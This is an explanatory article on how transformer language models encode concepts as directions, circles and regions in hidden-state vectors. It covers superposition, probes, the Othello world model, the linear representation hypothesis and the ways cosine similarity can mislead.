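# How Transformer Language Models Place Concepts in Hidden-State Vectors, and How Vector Size Limits What They Encode

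## What a hidden state is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Almost all current ones are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the text can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. Between the input text and the output probabilities, a transformer works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. After each layer of processing, it has one vector of fixed length at each position, called the hidden state. The number of coordinates in that vector is the model's width, d, which was 768 in a small 2019 model and is 16,384 in one of the widest open models.

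The model predicts the next word using only the last of these vectors. This vector must therefore differ between a French text and an English one, or between a sentence about a bank loan and one about a river bank, for the model to continue them differently. How does a list of d numbers represent such differences, and how many can it represent?

### One sentence through the model

A tokenizer first cuts text, such as the unfinished sentence "The soup is too", into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of V strings. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges frequent sequences into new entries. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Common words are single tokens, and rare words are split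 into several. In Meta's Llama 3, a token of English text averages 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each of the four words in "The soup is too" can count as one token.

Every token has its own row in the embedding matrix, a table of V rows and d columns whose entries the model learns in training. The model looks up the four rows, and those four vectors are the first hidden states. (GPT-2 also adds a learned vector that marks the position. Llama 3 works position into the attention step instead.)

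An embedding is a dense vector, meaning that nearly all its coordinates are nonzero. A one-hot code instead gives each token its own coordinate, which is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens therefore needs one-hot vectors with 50,257 coordinates, whereas embeddings in the smallest GPT-2 have only 768. Because tokens share these coordinates instead of each having its own, their embeddings can be similar to different degrees. The embedding of "soup" can be closer to that of "broth" than to that of "carburettor", while in a one-hot code all three are equally far apart.

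At this stage the hidden state at "too" contains nothing about soup. A model that stopped here, with zero layers, could predict the next token only from the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model can at best match the statistics of token pairs, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Each step computes a vector of d numbers, which the model adds to the current hidden state.

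Attention moves information between positions. A layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and for the position of "too" each head does the following:

1. It computes a weight for every position up to and including this one, by comparing vectors derived from their hidden states.
2. It multiplies each position's hidden state by a learned matrix, which gives a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers.
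3. It takes the weighted sum of those shorter vectors and multiplies it by a second matrix, which brings it back to d numbers.

If the weight on "soup" is high, the hidden state at "too" contains information from "soup". The feed-forward step, by contrast, works on one position at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it expands the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces the result to 4,096 numbers.

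After L layers the hidden state at a position is therefore a sum:

$$h_L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + f_l)$$

Here e is the embedding, and a_l and f_l are what attention and feed-forward added in layer l. The residual stream is this running sum, the sequence of hidden states at one position. Each term depends on everything that came before it. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so what one layer adds stays there until another adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, clearing room for later layers.

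The model normalises the input vector before each step to keep its coordinates at a steady scale. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. RMSNorm, used in Llama 3, does not subtract the mean, and divides by the square root of the average squared coordinate. In both models, the step receives a normalised copy and the stream itself is not normalised, so the sum above is exact.

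After the last layer the model normalises once more and computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit of token v is the dot product of the final hidden state with a learned vector u_v, the token's unembedding:

$$\ell_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

To get the probabilities, the model exponentiates the V logits and divides each exponential by their sum. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, according to Hugging Face's documentation, while many larger models learn two separate matrices. In both cases, the unembedding does not undo the embedding. If it did, a model with no layers would predict its input token as the next token, such as "too" after "too".

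### Length, dot product and angle

A dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Three coordinates are enough to see what it measures. Suppose the final hidden state at "too", after normalisation, is h = (2, 1, 2), and that three tokens have these unembedding vectors:

| Token | Unembedding | Dot product with h (logit) | Angle to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 27° |
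| Tuesday | (1, 2, −2) | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 90° |
| purple | (−1, 2, −2) | −2 + 2 − 4 = −4 | 116° |

With only these three tokens to choose from, "hot" gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. For h that is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and the three unembeddings have length 3 as well. Length and angle together fix the dot product:

$$a \cdot b = |a|\,|b| \cos\theta$$

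For "hot", this gives cos θ = 8/9, so θ is about 27 degrees. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is cos θ.

Vectors whose dot product is zero, such as h and the unembedding of "Tuesday", are orthogonal, meaning they are at right angles. Adding any amount of one to a vector leaves that vector's dot product with the other unchanged. This makes orthogonal directions ideal for storing separate pieces of information, since changing one doesn't affect the reading of another. The vector (2, −2, −1) is orthogonal to both h and the unembedding of "Tuesday", but no fourth nonzero vector is orthogonal to all three. In d dimensions, at most d nonzero vectors can all be orthogonal to one another.

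### Why a single coordinate usually means nothing

The architecture gives no reason to expect each coordinate of a hidden state to represent a separate concept, such as temperature or grammatical number. We can shrink the three orthogonal vectors of the last paragraph to length 1 and use them as new axes. In the new coordinates, h is (3, 0, 0) and the unembedding of "hot" is (8/3, 4/3, −1/3). Every coordinate has changed, but the dot product is still 3 × 8/3 = 8.

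The same trick works on a whole model. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate all the hidden states of a transformer with RMSNorm and cancel the rotation in the weights. The rotation applies to the embeddings and everything a layer adds to the stream, and the matrices that take input from the stream reverse it. The nonlinear functions inside the layers then receive the same numbers as before, so the logits are identical. LayerNorm needs an extra step because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm one.

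They also used the freedom to rotate the axes to shrink a model. At each layer, they aligned the axes with the directions in which the hidden states vary most, then deleted the axes with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples in the prompt.

A model therefore has infinitely many equivalent sets of coordinates, and there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with any of them. If a feature's direction is unrelated to the axes, each coordinate holds about 1/√d of its magnitude, which is 1/64 when the width d is 4,096. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model. The test loss, initially about 3.02, changed by far less than the difference between two training runs with different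 random seeds.

The same work examines an exception, in which some axes are special. In large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a 200-million-parameter model with a width of 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates. The experiments ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and made rounding error unlikely. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are written. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent instead, and the outlier coordinates did not appear. This is good evidence that Adam causes them, though it comes from a small model.

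*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in modern models mostly help predict frequent tokens, so these few dozen coordinates may be worth examining individually. If the rest of the hidden state represents a concept, it does so as a direction across many coordinates.

### More concepts than coordinates

The widths of real models are small compared with their vocabulary sizes. The table adds two open-weight model families from 2026, with figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Kimi K3's exact vocabulary size comes from its configuration file, as listed in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

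| Model | Width d | Layers | Vocabulary V | Tokens per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 768 | 12 | 50,257 | 65 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1,600 | 48 | 50,257 | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 128,000 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 128,000 | 16 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 128,000 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | about 128,000 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | about 128,000 | 18 |
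| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 93 | 163,840 | 23 |

A model's width does not grow in proportion to its parameter count. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to Lockwood's list, a width of 12,288. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many, but its width is a little over half that of GPT-3.

The two newest families also don't use a plain running sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams at each position and mixes them into one vector before each layer. In the Pro model, the four streams hold 28,672 numbers in total and the mixed vector holds 7,168. Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and computes weights that set how much each layer uses the results of earlier blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts at most nine vectors in any such mixture. In both designs, each layer still works on one vector of d numbers per position.

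If each token needed its own coordinate, the smallest GPT-2 could represent only 768 of its 50,257 tokens. Orthogonal directions would have the same limit, because a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions that are all perpendicular to each other. To continue text well, a model must also represent far more than tokens, including languages, people, chemical compounds, bugs in a program, sarcasm, and what each character in a story knows. The feed-forward steps of Llama 3 8B contain 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons, each with its own vector to add to a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

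In *The fixed length bottleneck and the feed forward network*, Thomas (2025) describes a learner's worry that, however long the text, the choice of the next token depends only on what fits in one vector of 768 numbers. Thomas suspected an error in his reasoning, but the premise is correct for the final step of the computation.

Since the models work, their concepts must share the space along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This sharing causes errors when too many concepts are present at once. How much fits depends on what one counts. A vector space can have room for an enormous number of directions even when only a few features can be read from any one vector. The number of distinct states is a separate quantity, which is finite because computers store each coordinate in a limited number of bits. The number of tokens that can ever have the highest logit is also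 a separate quantity.

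## What it means for a concept to have a position

When researchers say where a concept is in a model's hidden states, they may mean any of five things:

- a point: the hidden state at one token of one text, at one layer
- a centroid: the average of many such points
- a direction: the way hidden states shift when the concept is present
- a region: for example, all hidden states whose dot product with some vector is above a threshold
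- a curved surface: for example, a circle on which related concepts lie in order

A concept can have several of these at once, and the most useful one depends on the concept.

### "Bank" in two contexts

In Llama 3, the word "bank" always starts with the same embedding, whether it means a riverbank or a lender. Its hidden states differ between the two meanings only after attention brings in information from earlier words. Attention can't bring in information from later words, so in "the bank loan" the hidden state at "bank" contains no information from "loan". The made-up example below therefore puts the clue first. Its hidden states have only two coordinates, to keep the arithmetic short.

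| Text | Hidden state at "bank" | Dot product with (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| She rowed to the bank | (0, 4) | −4 |
| Reeds grew along the bank | (2, 6) | −2 |
| He owed money to the bank | (8, 2) | 14 |
| The auditor called the bank | (10, 0) | 20 |

All four points differ, so each point is the position of one occurrence, not of a word or a sense. The average of the four is (5, 3), which is far from all of them. Averaging each sense separately works better and gives (1, 5) for rivers and (9, 1) for money.

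The difference between these two centroids is (8, −4), which points the same way as (2, −1). The dot product with (2, −1) orders the four uses along a line. A threshold of 7, halfway between the centroids, divides the line into two regions, one for each sense. A curved surface would add nothing, because there is no series of intermediate meanings between a riverbank and a lender.

The direction adds information beyond the two centroids only if it also separates the senses of other words. If (2, −1) represents finance in general, it should separate the "interest" on a loan from an "interest" in birds.

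### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, made these measurements on real models. They took the hidden states of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives from an early layer of the smallest GPT-2. They grouped these into two clusters without using any labels, and took the difference between the two centroids as a direction. They then found a direction with each of four other methods, including a trained classifier. The cosine similarity between any two of the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. All five methods therefore seem to have found roughly the same direction.

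In ordinary web text, Tigges and colleagues selected the tokens whose dot products with the sentiment direction were in the top or bottom 0.1%. GPT-4's labels of positive or negative for these tokens agreed with the direction in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. Most tokens in the middle range were neutral. The direction therefore identifies sentiment reliably at its two ends but is poor at separating "fairly good" from "neutral". The researchers take the crowded middle as a sign of superposition, with other features overlapping this direction.

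A token's sentiment can also change from layer to layer. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" starts on the negative side and ends on the positive side. Of 27 negated examples, 96% switched sides between the first and tenth layers. The model encodes sentiment at commas as well as at emotional words. When the researchers removed the sentiment direction from the hidden states, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on real film reviews. Removing it only at the commas caused nearly half of this loss.

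One dimension seems to be enough for sentiment. Interventions on two or three dimensions flipped fewer of the model's sentiment classifications than interventions on one.

### Days of the week

Each day of the week can have its own centroid, but a single "day" direction works badly. On a line from Monday to Sunday the two ends would be farthest apart, although Monday follows Sunday. A circle avoids this. If the days have numbers n from 0 to 6, day n can sit at

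$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

Moving forward one day is then a rotation of about 51 degrees. Three such rotations lead from Saturday to Tuesday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. They grouped similar vectors from the list and looked at the shape each group traced out. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order on circles.

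Two unrelated features plotted against each other can also fill a plane, as latitude and longitude do. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Real data meets this definition only to some degree, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 vectors on how closely each one meets it. The group for days of the week ranked 9th, and the group for months ranked 28th.

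To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. On the equivalent task for months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers then moved the hidden state at the day's name to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in it to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Mistral also placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which suggests that it represents time on a continuous scale.

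GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, and guessing would get about 7, so a neat arrangement of points does not mean the model can use it.

Each day on the circle still has its own direction. The dot product with Tuesday's vector is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and below zero for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. A test for "is it Tuesday?" would find a direction but would not show that all seven directions lie in the same plane.

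### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers have a size, which suggests a line, but also a last digit, which repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the hidden state at a number a from 0 to 99 with a generalised spiral:

$$h(a) \approx a\,r + \sum_{T} \left[\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,p_T + \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,q_T\right], \quad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

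Here r, p_T and q_T are fixed vectors with d coordinates each. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same position on the circle with period 10, and the term a r distinguishes them.

The test ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state at that number with the one for the right number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 8.3 on average. Using the spiral's approximation of the right hidden state raised it by 7.2. The spiral has nine dimensions, and an approximation from the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most raised the logit by 6.1. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the spiral's result is not just due to a formula flexible enough to fit anything.

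For addition, this is strong evidence. But the nine directions did better than the spiral for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models' representation of numbers must contain something that the formula leaves out.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features as directions. A common distinction, from Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), is between a strong version, in which all features that a model uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) loosens the strong version to "all or the vast majority" of features and allows the directions in the weak version to be approximate. It also notes that a direction with only some of the properties of an ideal linear representation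 is often good enough for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding or subtracting the direction.

The circles and spirals are counterexamples to the strong version if "direction" means a single dimension. In a later comment, Smith wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong". Smith still considers the weak version well supported, in the sense that one can often find uncontroversial examples of it.

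The word "linear" has a second meaning. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly. For features to behave linearly, the model must combine them by adding their vectors and must represent a more intense feature with a longer vector. A circle of the days of the week can meet both conditions, because the model can add Tuesday's vector to the rest of the hidden state and can represent a stronger signal for Tuesday with a longer vector at the same angle. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a plane.

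Olah considers the second meaning more important, because most methods for analysing models would need little change if some features had two dimensions, but would need rethinking if features did not add up. Recurrent networks, an older type of network, pose a clearer challenge to linearity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of them represent a token's position in the sequence using concentric layers, like an onion.

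### Three tests for a direction

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three things researchers mean by a linear representation, each with its own test.

One way to test whether a concept has a position is to train a linear probe. Researchers collect hidden states from texts with known labels, such as French and English, and fit a vector whose dot product with the hidden state predicts the label. They then check the predictions on new texts. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned a different feature. If more of the French texts than the English texts were about men, the probe might partly detect whether a text is about men.

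Another test compares matched pairs of words. If gender is a direction, then "queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man", and the same should hold for every such pair. This test only works for concepts that come in pairs. It can't be applied to the Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the bridge has no such counterpart. Parallel differences between token vectors also don't show that the model shifts its hidden states along the same line when it processes a text.

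The remaining test is to add the vector to a hidden state and see whether the output changes as expected, for example from English to French. If it does, this shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally represents the feature this way, because a large addition can produce hidden states that never occur in ordinary use.

At the model's output the three tests are closely connected. The log-odds of two tokens are the difference between their logits, so for the final hidden state h (after normalisation)

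$$\ln\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

If the matched pairs align perfectly, each difference is a positive multiple of one vector g. The dot product h · g then gives the log-odds of female over male for every pair, up to a scale factor, so g is an ideal probe. Adding a vector v to h changes these log-odds in proportion to v · g. It does not affect the choice between English and French if v is orthogonal to the corresponding vector for language.

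Even in this ideal case, the vector added to change a concept can differ from the vector used to read it. Park and colleagues define another dot product, the causal inner product, that makes the two vectors the same.

The third test often gives a partial result. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of film reviews with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component of the hidden state along a sentiment direction. In Pythia-1.4B, the best of their five directions, which they had optimised for this effect, flipped the verdict for 100% of reviews written to a template but only 53.5% of real ones. The other four flipped 12% to 17% of the real reviews, and a random direction flipped 0.6%.

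### The Othello model

A negative result from a probe can also mislead. The best-known case involves a small transformer, with eight layers and a width of 512, that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, with no description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could still recover the state of the board from the hidden states, while linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence that the model represented the board non-linearly.

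In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of labeling each square as black, white or empty. They trained new probes with these labels on 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Method | Labels | Lowest accuracy in any layer | Highest accuracy in any layer |
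|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state | black, white, empty | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Let s be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when s × t = +1. No weighted sum of s and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A linear probe can therefore fail to tell black discs from white ones even when the model represents both s and t as directions.

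*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whose disc it is also matters more for the task, because the rules for a legal move depend only on that. This separate study got nearly the same accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

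Nanda and colleagues also ran the intervention test. In 1,000 positions, they added a direction to the hidden states to change the owner of one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the older method, which edited the hidden states through a non-linear probe. The strongest evidence that the representation is linear is that adding a single vector works as well as the more complicated edit. A successful intervention alone would not have settled the question, because the non-linear edit also succeeded.

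The board explains only part of how this model plays. In the second half of the game, the model often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, so it must also have some way to find them without the full board.

### Why training might produce directions

The training objective does not explicitly require language models to represent concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why these directions form, using a simplified model of language in which m yes-or-no concepts determine the next token. Each context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

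Their first argument is about contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned the same odds of female to male in all of these contexts, for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. The formula for log-odds above then implies that the vectors "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the final hidden state of every such context. The two vectors can therefore differ only in directions where these hidden states have no component. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is very strict for real language.

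Their second argument is about contexts that determine gender. After a text that requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be close to zero. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the dot product between the hidden state and the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". If the hidden states are held fixed, the direction of this vector difference converges to the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every such pair of words, so in the limit all the differences are parallel. If training also adjusts the hidden states, and the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, the differences between hidden states also align with the differences between word vectors.

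These proofs cover a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions, vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. In Llama 2, the researchers compared the hidden states for French and Spanish versions of the same texts. The difference between the hidden states was more similar to the matching difference between tokens than to unrelated token differences, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

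A more basic limit of the theory is that its proofs cover only the last layer, because the formula for log-odds contains only the final hidden state. But most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the model. The sentiment directions, for example, worked best on real reviews when they came from middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

Training data also appears to affect which relations a model represents linearly. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear relations between things that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives.

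### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of these papers rely on the hypothesis to justify linear probes and similar tools. The survey's main criticism is that the usual, weak version, which says that some features are directions, cannot be disproved. If a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some". Positive results also don't establish a general law, since a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 is no evidence about how a newer model represents politeness.

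Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature has a linear representation there if some matrix W and offset c satisfy

$$\text{average error of } \big(W h + c\big) \text{ as a prediction of the feature} \le \delta$$

where h is the hidden state at that layer, the average is over the dataset and δ is a tolerance stated in advance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which needs an intervention.

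The Othello result fits this form. In the fifth of the layers tested, on held-out games, a linear map distinguishes "mine or yours" with 99% accuracy but fails to distinguish "black or white" at any strict tolerance. Stated this way, the hypothesis is a long list of small claims rather than a general law about neural networks, and each claim can be tested. A proof about the last layer then no longer counts as support for a probe in a middle layer.

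Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that claims should also specify which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. A group action is a set of such changes together with a rule for how each object transforms under them. For example, a hidden state (2, 1) and a probe (1, 1) have a dot product of 3. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of two, the hidden state becomes (4, 1), and the probe must become (½, 1) to keep the dot product at 3. A vector that researchers add to hidden states would have its first coordinate doubled, as the hidden state does, while the probe's is halved. The added vector and the probe are therefore different kinds of object, even though a program stores both as lists of d numbers.

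Such stretching changes angles and cosine similarities, which are preserved only if the allowed changes are rotations and uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues give an example from work on why models refuse harmful requests. Researchers added a vector to hidden states, where its length mattered, and separately removed its direction, where its length did not matter. They reported both results as evidence for a single "refusal direction". Both experiments are valid, but the first tests a vector and the second tests only its direction. Yao and colleagues propose a standard for reporting results and make no new prediction about what models represent.

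Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to extend the hypothesis to categories, which often have no natural opposite. They represented a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the vectors of its members at the corners, and tested this in Gemma and Llama 3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same shapes appear almost everywhere, including where the theory predicts they should not, which would make finding them weak evidence for the theory.

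*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents each concept as a region instead. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space into two halves, one of which is where the attribute holds. A concept is the region where the halves for all its attributes overlap. The money sense of "bank" might be the overlap of "is an institution" and "handles money". Adding attributes makes the region smaller, so "eagle" lies inside "bird" because it has all the attributes of "bird" and more.

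Xiong tested this on WordNet terms in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using attribute labels from GPT-4o. The half-spaces reached F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 82% to 83% for animal attributes and 70% to 72% for event attributes. A simpler method based on class averages scored 50% to 64% for animals, and random directions scored 45%. Many attributes therefore have a usable direction and threshold, though with many errors.

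There is less support for the larger claim that concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a closest common special case. Any yes-or-no table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, whether or not it came from a language model, so the theorem is not evidence about the models. The examples are also mixed. The generalisations of "sparrow" and "robin" sensibly included "songbird", but the top results for the overlap of "horse" and "zebra" were "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare".

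## What cosine similarity measures, and when it misleads

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose a model's vectors for "soup", "broth" and "carburettor" are (2, 3, 6), (3, 6, 2) and (6, −2, −3). Each has length 7, the square root of 4 + 9 + 36. The dot product of "soup" and "broth" is 6 + 18 + 12 = 36, so their cosine similarity is 36/49, or 0.73. The dot product of "soup" and "carburettor" is 12 − 6 − 18 = −12, so their cosine similarity is −12/49, or −0.24.

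Doubling the vector for "broth" doubles both the dot product and its length, so the cosine stays at 0.73. Cosine similarity therefore depends only on direction. If a longer vector means a feature is more strongly present, the cosine does not reflect that.

Whether a cosine of 0.73 is evidence of a relation depends on the cosines between unrelated vectors in the same space and on whether training fixes the angles between vectors at all.

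### The baseline for unrelated vectors

Two random directions in d dimensions can be written as vectors a and b of length 1. Rotating the axes does not change the cosine between them, so we can rotate until a is (1, 0, ..., 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of b. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates of b add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

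| Dimensions d | Standard deviation of the cosine | A cosine of 0.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 1 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 5.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 12.8 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 25.6 |

In 25 dimensions, about one in three random pairs of vectors has a cosine above 0.2 or below -0.2. In 768 dimensions, the size of the hidden states in the smallest GPT-2, fewer than one in ten million does. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found in that model had cosines of at least 0.73 with each other, which is 20 standard deviations above the average of zero for random pairs.

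A search through many pairs needs a stricter standard. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form 1.26 billion pairs, and if their vectors were random, about 30 pairs would still have cosines above 0.2 or below −0.2.

The width of a model can also overstate the number of dimensions that matter. If vectors with 768 coordinates vary in only 25 directions, the baseline is that of 25 dimensions. In less extreme cases, one can estimate an effective number of dimensions from the variances λ along the principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variation:

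$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose 10 of 768 directions each have 100 times the variance of each of the others. The effective number of dimensions is then about 31, and the cosines of unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of roughly 0.18, compared with 0.036 (1/√768) if all directions had equal variance. A cosine of 0.2 would be strong evidence of a relation if the variances were equal, but it is almost no evidence when they are this uneven. Measuring the cosines of random pairs of real hidden states from the same layer is therefore safer than relying on 1/√d.

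### A shared offset

The derivation assumed that the average vector is zero. Real hidden states are often anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions much more than in others. One cause is an offset m that all of them share. If each hidden state is m plus an unrelated vector of length r, the typical cosine between two of them is

$$\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + r^2}$$

If two vectors share an offset and their individual parts are orthogonal, their cosine is 0.5 when the offset is as long as each individual part, and 0.9 when it is three times as long. A few large coordinates can also raise the cosine between unrelated vectors. Suppose 765 coordinates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and three others are always close to 20. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 0.61, almost entirely because of those three coordinates.

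According to *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), Ethayarajh and, separately, Gao and colleagues reported in 2019 that hidden states cluster in a narrow cone. Work from 2021 and 2022 traced much of this clustering to outlier coordinates like those described in the first section.

The usual remedy for an offset is to subtract the mean before computing cosines. This can change which vectors are most similar. The four made-up vectors below have a mean of (10, 0).

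| Token | Vector | Cosine with "soup" | Vector minus mean | Cosine with "soup" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | (11, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| carburettor | (9, 1) | 0.9998 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| broth | (13, 3) | 0.991 | (3, 3) | 1 |
| Tuesday | (7, −5) | 0.758 | (−3, −5) | −0.97 |

Before the subtraction, "carburettor" is the nearest neighbour of "soup". Afterwards it is unrelated, and "broth" points in exactly the same direction as "soup".

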